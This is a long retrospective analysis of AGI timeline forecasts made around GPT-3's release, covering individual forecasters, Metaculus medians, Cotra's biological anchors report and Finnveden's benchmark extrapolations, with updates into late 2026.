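Several participants revisited their forecasts in the following years. The one whose median was 2079 moved it to around 2060 and cut the chance of AGI arriving after 2100 from 39% to 25%, mostly because they now thought the world might spend more than 1% of its output on AI development. They still expected regulation, unreliable systems and the difficulty of automating physical work to delay AGI.

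The largest change came from someone who in 2020 gave AGI only a 21% chance of arriving before 2100 and a 52% chance of never arriving. This person first noticed that they had been picturing an AI that could do any task and be trusted to do it safely. An AI that could beat people at any well-defined game seemed much closer. Then, in March 2022, somebody talked to them for many hours about the scaling hypothesis, and they began to see a path to AGI by 2040. They later forecast a 54% chance of AGI by 2053. GPT-3 had been public for nearly two years by the time of that conversation, so its results alone hadn't persuaded them.

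Kokotajlo's forecasts are the best documented. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI advances very quickly. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects his median forecasts from 2018 onwards. The table adds his forecast from the thread.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Basis |
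|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Reconstructed from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| August 2020 | late 2034 | The thread |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Date of a "point of no return" |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything |

The first two medians are each guessed from a single probability. It is safer to say that early in 2020 he gave a 40% chance by 2040, and in August 50% by late 2034. That is a large change over a period that includes GPT-3's release, and his argument in the thread relied on GPT-3's scaling trends. But the AI Futures Project gives no reason for the change, and his forecast had already moved by ten points before GPT-3. The November date may also exaggerate the change, because people could lose control of events before AGI exists.

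A year after the thread, he put his median at about 2030 but lowered his probability for the years up to 2025, after learning more about what scaling involved. He wrote that to scale up by more than four orders of magnitude, companies would have to build new chip factories as well as spend more money.

Others who had studied the question for as long as Kokotajlo still disagreed widely with him in November 2023. In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, published that month, three forecasters gave their median time until AI could do 99% of the jobs people then did remotely. Kokotajlo answered 4 years, Cotra 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI 40.

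### The forecasts of late 2026

Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

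They changed much more in November. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

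All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

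Lifland and colleagues support the new dates with several calculations, most of which point to some time between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these start from the same METR estimate or from Anthropic's own reports about its staff's productivity, so their agreement is less impressive than it seems. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. At the low end, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

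*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) surveys how people reacted. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people were making changes that the evidence had justified months earlier. Many sceptics remain, but Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, who had argued for gradual progress in 2021, sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

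The next table compares some of the curves from 2020 by the probability of arrival before 2030. The figures for Perez and the doubling rule are estimates based on their stated assumptions.

| Forecast from August 2020 | What had to arrive | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Transformative AI | 39% |
| Perez | One model that sees, talks, acts and reasons | about 20% |
| Doubling rule, counted from 1956 | AGI, undefined | about 13% |
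| Martin | An agent that can plan | 5% |
| Forecast with the 2079 median | Radical economic or scientific progress | just over 5% |

A standard way to grade forecasts is by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If AGI arrives before 2030, Kokotajlo beats Martin by a factor of nearly 8 (39% against 5%). If it doesn't, Martin wins by a factor of only 1.6 (95% against 61%). On this scoring, Kokotajlo's forecast has the better prospects for anyone who now puts the chance of AGI before 2030 above about 18%:

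$$p \ln\frac{0.39}{0.05} > (1-p)\ln\frac{0.95}{0.61} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.18$$

Most of the November forecasts imply a much higher chance than that, but Kokotajlo helped write the most prominent of them, so he is partly judging his own work. His own forecast was also too early in one respect, since he gave transformative AI about a 33% chance by 2026. If that figure and the 39% come from the same probability distribution, he left only about 6% for the rest of the decade, which is when he now expects it.

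Each was partly right about planning. Language models learned to carry out long tasks within a few years, much sooner than Martin thought likely. But this happened after developers added reinforcement learning to text prediction, and Martin had said that AGI might come by 2035 if people built planning on top of a model like GPT-3. His mistake was mainly about how long that would take.

Perez's sequence has held up best. He expected a language model, then vision, then action, with all three in place by about 2029. GPT-6 Astra had reached the last step by September 2026. But Perez gave this kind of path only a 25% chance, and gave 75% to a future in which fundamental breakthroughs came first. As with orthonormal's forecast, his accuracy depends on whether reinforcement learning counts as a breakthrough, and that question matters more to his accuracy than any of the dates he chose.

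## Metaculus and the Open Philanthropy report: what organised forecasts did with GPT-3

Few people who posted forecasts in the summer of 2020 had an earlier one on record for comparison. The forecasting site Metaculus, where users can revise their answers at any time, had been collecting forecasts of AGI since January. That summer, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy was also finishing a long report on when AI might transform the world, and she had largely designed it before GPT-3 came out. These two sources show how much forecasts based on a fixed question or a written method changed after GPT-3.

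### The Metaculus question

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) sets out the conditions. A single software system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- Reliably pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
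- Score at least 90% on a robust set of pronoun puzzles, such as Winogrande.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. In 2016 this meant a score of 600.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

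The system must also be able to explain its answer to an exam question, or describe what it is doing in the game. This stops developers from bundling four specialised programs together. A credible statement from the developers is enough to settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

GPT-3 met none of these conditions. It came closest on Winogrande, with 77.7%, but a fine-tuned model had already scored 84.6%. It couldn't process images, so it couldn't attempt the exam or the game as specified. Someone could therefore find GPT-3 very impressive and still expect the other conditions to take a long time. A system could also pass all four tests without being able to do most people's jobs, so a forecast for this question isn't a forecast for transformative AI. One Metaculus user wondered how many forecasters had read the fine print. Another thought the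 Atari game kept the question from being far removed from AGI.

A harder Metaculus question requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning and to show robotic skill and expertise in many fields. Users were still discussing its wording around August 2020, so it has no forecast from before GPT-3.

### From 2050 to 2032, and most of the way back

The community median on the easier question changed considerably. The figures for early 2020 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the February 2021 figure from *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), and the latest from Metaculus itself. Users of the site recorded the other figures in discussions.

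| When | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| November 2020 | 2032 |
| February 2021 | 2036 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Spring 2022, before several new AI papers | about 2042 |
| Spring 2022, after them | 2036 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 |
| Late 2025 | November 2027 |

The median fell by about 18 years between early 2020 and August, much more than Irpan's five years but less than the fiction reader's 30. Some of the drop may have come before the paper, and the table can't isolate GPT-3's effect because published accounts don't cover the days just before 28 May 2020.

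The median may also have moved because new people joined. The Decoder reports about 20 forecasters at first and 747 by 2023. Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, and one user explained that the number of new predictions needed to change the community figure substantially is roughly the square root of the number of forecasters. That is about 17 for the 298 forecasters in spring 2022, but only four or five for 20 forecasters. In early 2020, a few enthusiasts could therefore have moved the median by years without anyone changing their mind.

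Users raised the same problem in 2022, when the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in a month while the median fell. One asked whether earlier forecasters had changed their answers or newcomers with shorter timelines had arrived, which the median alone can't show.

The reversal is harder to explain as a response to GPT-3. By October 2021 the median was back at 2047, although nobody had found the model less capable than it had seemed. One user suggested that forecasters were reacting to the lack of a GPT-4. That would be reasonable up to a point, and Andy Jones had admitted that spring that companies had scaled up much more slowly than he had feared. But one quiet year seems a poor reason to add 15 years to a forecast that had put AGI 12 years away. Either the 2032 figure had been too early or the forecasters overreacted to the delay.

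Metaculus users had responded to an AI surprise much more clearly in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional Go player. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*, their probability that a Go program would beat a professional rose from 30% to 90%, and would have gone higher but for a dispute over whether the match was official enough. Unlike that match, which nearly settled the question, GPT-3's results settled no part of the AGI question, so each forecaster had to decide what they implied about games, exams and the next decade.

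In February 2021, when the median forecast was 2036, the middle half of the probability ran from 2029 to 2059. Users gave about a 10% chance to the next few years and another 10% to a wait of more than a century. If the probability was spread evenly within each quarter of the distribution, each year just before the median had about a 3.6% chance, and each year just after it about 1.1%. Moving the median four years earlier, to 2032, would then have required shifting about 14 percentage points of probability, more than the 12 needed to move it 11 years later, to 2047.

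### Ninety-six years in a week

Another Metaculus question asked when transformative economic growth would occur. A commenter on *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* reported a 25% chance before 2058, 50% before 2093 and 75% before 2165, then noted that the median had jumped to 2189 within about a week.

The flatness of the curve could partly explain this. Each year between 2093 and 2165 had only about 0.35% of the probability, so a shift of 3.5 percentage points was enough to move the median by a decade, which makes a movement of that size on such a question almost uninformative.

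But flatness doesn't explain a jump of 96 years, because the forecast chance of growth by 2189 fell from more than 75% to 50%. Nothing about GPT-3 was a reason to expect growth so much later. The change seems more likely to have come from a few new forecasts, or a different reading of the question, than from news about AI. The AGI question may have been steadier, but the date of a change in a Metaculus median is weak evidence about GPT-3 unless one also knows who changed their forecast and why.

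By February 2021 Metaculus had a question on whether the odds its users gave to human-level machine intelligence by 2040 would triple within a month, for instance by going from 60% to 81.8%. This is a clever way to forecast surprises, but the growth forecast shows that estimates can also jump when nothing surprising has happened.

### Estimating a training run from a brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it. She worked on the report mainly from May 2019 to July 2020 and shared it on LessWrong that September as *Draft report on AI timelines*. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the approach is appealing because, if computing power is the main bottleneck, a forecaster can work with a measurable quantity instead of guessing at future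 discoveries.

Cotra started with the human brain, which by her central estimate does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ operations a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many, because the neural networks of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than brains. That gave her $10^{16}$ operations per "subjective second", the time a model takes to do the work a person does in one second.

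Cotra then estimated the number of parameters. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. Judging by how fast people speak, read and react, a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, and dividing $10^{16}$ by that range gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ parameters. She centred her estimate on about $3 \times 10^{14}$, which is slightly fewer than the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in the brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

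Larger models need more training data, so she extrapolated the amount from earlier experiments. Her formula was

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per subjective second, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants that describe how data needs grow with size. The remaining term, $H$, is the "effective horizon length". It is roughly how many subjective seconds of work a model has to do before the training process can tell whether it did well. A text predictor gets feedback after every token. A model learning to run a company might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good.

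If $H$ is one second and training takes $10^{15}$ examples, the formula gives

$$10^{16} \times 1 \times 10^{15} = 10^{31} \text{ operations}$$

Cotra's median estimates ranged from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ operations, depending on the horizon. The low end is about 32 million times the number OpenAI used to train GPT-3. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

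She had reasons for taking both short and long horizons seriously. Models with short horizons could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the valuable work people did. For customer service, she proposed training a model on web text, fine-tuning it on call transcripts, and improving it further with people's ratings of its answers. But transformative abilities might be ones that evolution had shaped over whole generations, and training a model to have them might require much longer episodes.

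### When somebody could pay for it

At Andy Jones's higher price of $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, $10^{31}$ operations would have cost about $116 trillion in 2020, more than the world's yearly output. Cotra therefore projected how far the cost would fall as hardware got cheaper and better algorithms reduced the computation needed, and how much more companies would spend. According to one reader, she projected that algorithms would improve by about a factor of ten per decade.

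Suppose this continued for 20 years and hardware became ten times cheaper. The cost would fall by a factor of 1,000, to $116 billion, which a government or a group of very large companies might pay. At $10^{38}$ operations, the cost would still be ten million times that. A forecast from this model therefore depends mostly on how much weight the forecaster gives to short horizons.

Cotra spread most of her probability over six hypotheses, three of which used the formula above with short, medium and long horizons. Another kept the brain's computing speed but assumed the model would need only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The last two started from the computation done by a brain in one lifetime and by all of evolution, respectively. Epoch AI notes that she left 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were too low.

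Cotra's best guess was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median around 2050. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's account of the report, gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The model itself estimates when enough computation will be affordable. Cotra told a LessWrong reader that turning this into a date for transformative AI takes further judgement, because something else might hold AI back or another route might produce it sooner.

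### How Cotra treated GPT-3

The report's basic design can't have come from GPT-3. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, and Cotra wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had finished most of it before July. She had less than two months to take the GPT-3 paper into account in that text, though she could still have adjusted her weights later.

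GPT-3's scale bears on Cotra's lifetime hypothesis. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, a brain does about $10^{24}$ in its first 32 years. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with nearly a third of that, and the result was plainly not equivalent to an adult. This is a reason to doubt the very lowest estimates, though it doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a better method might have achieved more with the same computation. Cotra marked those estimates down in any case, and she and Daniel Kokotajlo later discussed one argument for doing so: if so little computing power were enough, somebody would probably have built such a system already.

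LessWrong readers pressed Cotra on a more optimistic interpretation. One pointed out that the largest models had been growing a hundredfold a year, and that at this rate they would reach 100 trillion parameters, roughly the human level, within two years. Cotra answered that someone who thought a brain-sized GPT would be transformative could express that view in her framework by putting a lot of weight on the short-horizon hypothesis, perhaps with an even shorter horizon than she had assumed.

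She thought this plausible but not highly probable. Before looking at the evidence, she would have expected a transformative model to need longer horizons than GPT-3, and she didn't think the GPT-3 paper or the work that followed it clearly showed otherwise. She put a combined 25% on the short-horizon and lifetime hypotheses in her best guess, and 50% in her aggressive version.

Cotra doubted that predicting the next token would teach a model to do things whose success becomes clear only much later, and the paper's short benchmarks couldn't settle whether it would. This was a more precise reason for caution than most of GPT-3's critics gave. She could hold this view while accepting that the model had learned something from its prompts and that larger models would do better. The reader's extrapolation of model size soon failed. PaLM, in 2022, was only about three times GPT-3's size.

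In a question-and-answer session in February 2021, Kokotajlo asked Ajeya Cotra to imagine that transformative AI had arrived by 2025 and explain how. Cotra replied that a horizon of about one token had probably been enough, with a model of around 10 trillion parameters. She pictured a scaled-up predictor of text or code, perhaps with some simple planning or search, that might quickly train more powerful successors. In that scenario, she said, she would also have been wrong to read so much into AI's revenue, which was low and had seemed to be growing smoothly.

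Kokotajlo described his timelines as like Cotra's, with exceptions. They used much the same framework, but his median was about 2032, 18 years earlier than hers. One admirer compared the framework to a climate model, arguing that people who disagreed with its results should change the inputs instead of averaging its date with dates from other methods. The framework was useful in that way, and it showed which number the two sides disagreed about, but it didn't settle their argument over GPT-3.

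Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the approach altogether. He argued that the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much a machine needs, because a machine can do the same job in a different way, and nobody can predict how much computation a new method will save. This is a strong objection to the precise dates, but it does less damage to the broad claim that more computation makes more methods workable, which was also the main lesson enthusiasts drew from GPT-3.

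### Finnveden's use of the benchmark scores

In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried a more direct way of forecasting from the GPT-3 paper. In his post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, he rescaled the scores of all eight models so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result. He plotted them against each model's loss and extended the trends. He then used the scaling law to estimate how much computation each further drop in loss would take.

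He found that GPT-3's scores mostly continued the trend set by the smaller models, except on arithmetic and a few other tasks. Both nostalgebraist and Gwern could cite this as support for their views.

Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing around $1 billion. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough. He thought five or six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. He lowered this to between $10 billion and $100 billion after allowing for better software and for obstacles such as a shortage of data. Five to ten years of hardware improvements might cut the cost by another factor of ten.

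These are estimates of cost, and turning them into dates requires a guess about spending. They also depend on the scaling law holding at least 360 times past the point where Kaplan and colleagues had expected it to fail.

A more basic limit is that the benchmarks are short questions with known answers. Finnveden thought a model with near-perfect scores could automate a good deal of routine language work, but probably not most of the economy. To connect this to Cotra's framework, he treated his extrapolation as a guess at how large a model must be to match people on short tasks. His guess was close to her median size, which mildly supports her estimate of $P$ but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about $H$.

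GPT-4 provided a partial test of Finnveden's curves in March 2023. It was trained with an estimated 67 times as much computation as GPT-3, and OpenAI reported that it scored 87.5% on Winogrande, about ten points higher than GPT-3. Finnveden had expected roughly this result, a large improvement but not a near-perfect score. The score was just below the 90% threshold in the Metaculus question. Some of the gain may have come from better data and training methods, which Finnveden's curves left out.

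### Ten years off the median in 2022

Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022. She now gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved ten years earlier, and her odds of arrival by 2036 had roughly tripled:

$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85} \approx 3.1$$

Much of this came from reconsidering what AI would have to do to start a transformation. She now thought a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research, might be enough. Such a system might not need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, as people do. If developers could train it directly on large amounts of research and programming work, short horizons became more plausible. Few-shot learning therefore mattered less to her new forecast than one might expect.

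Cotra also began to treat a scaled-up GPT as a separate possibility with its own weight. GPT-3 had made this possibility concrete, but its scores were already public when she published the median of 2050, and she gave the possibility more weight only after further arguments and results. By then, deep learning had kept improving for two more years without any major sign that scaling had stopped working, and progress in some areas had been surprisingly fast.

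A reader noticed that Cotra's new numbers implied a 3.75% chance per year that AI would transform the world between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% per year in the 2040s. If it hadn't happened by 2040, she would be giving it just a 20% chance in the following decade. Cotra defended the general shape because spending on training was growing fast from a low base and couldn't keep doing so once a single model cost tens of billions of dollars. The reader accepted this but replied that such a sharp drop would require being very sure the slowdown would come right around 2040. Spreading the slowdown over more years would have raised the chance for the 2040s.

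### The report in 2026

In February 2026 Scott Alexander looked back at the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credited Cotra with getting the scaling hypothesis right and predicting the AI boom, and thought events had mostly supported her assumptions against her critics at the time. But he no longer considered a date in the 2050s plausible. He wrote that current discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that only people who expected existing methods to fail gave later dates.

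GPT-6 Astra, one of the largest training runs by the autumn of 2026, used an estimated total of nearly $10^{27}$ operations, about a ten-thousandth of the $10^{31}$ at the bottom of Cotra's range of medians. If algorithms became ten times more efficient per decade, they would have closed that gap by only a factor of about four since 2020. If Astra or a model of similar size proves transformative, Cotra will have overestimated the computation required by a factor of thousands, or greatly underestimated how fast methods would improve. Her 2020 forecast would then have been too late, although she was right about what would drive progress.
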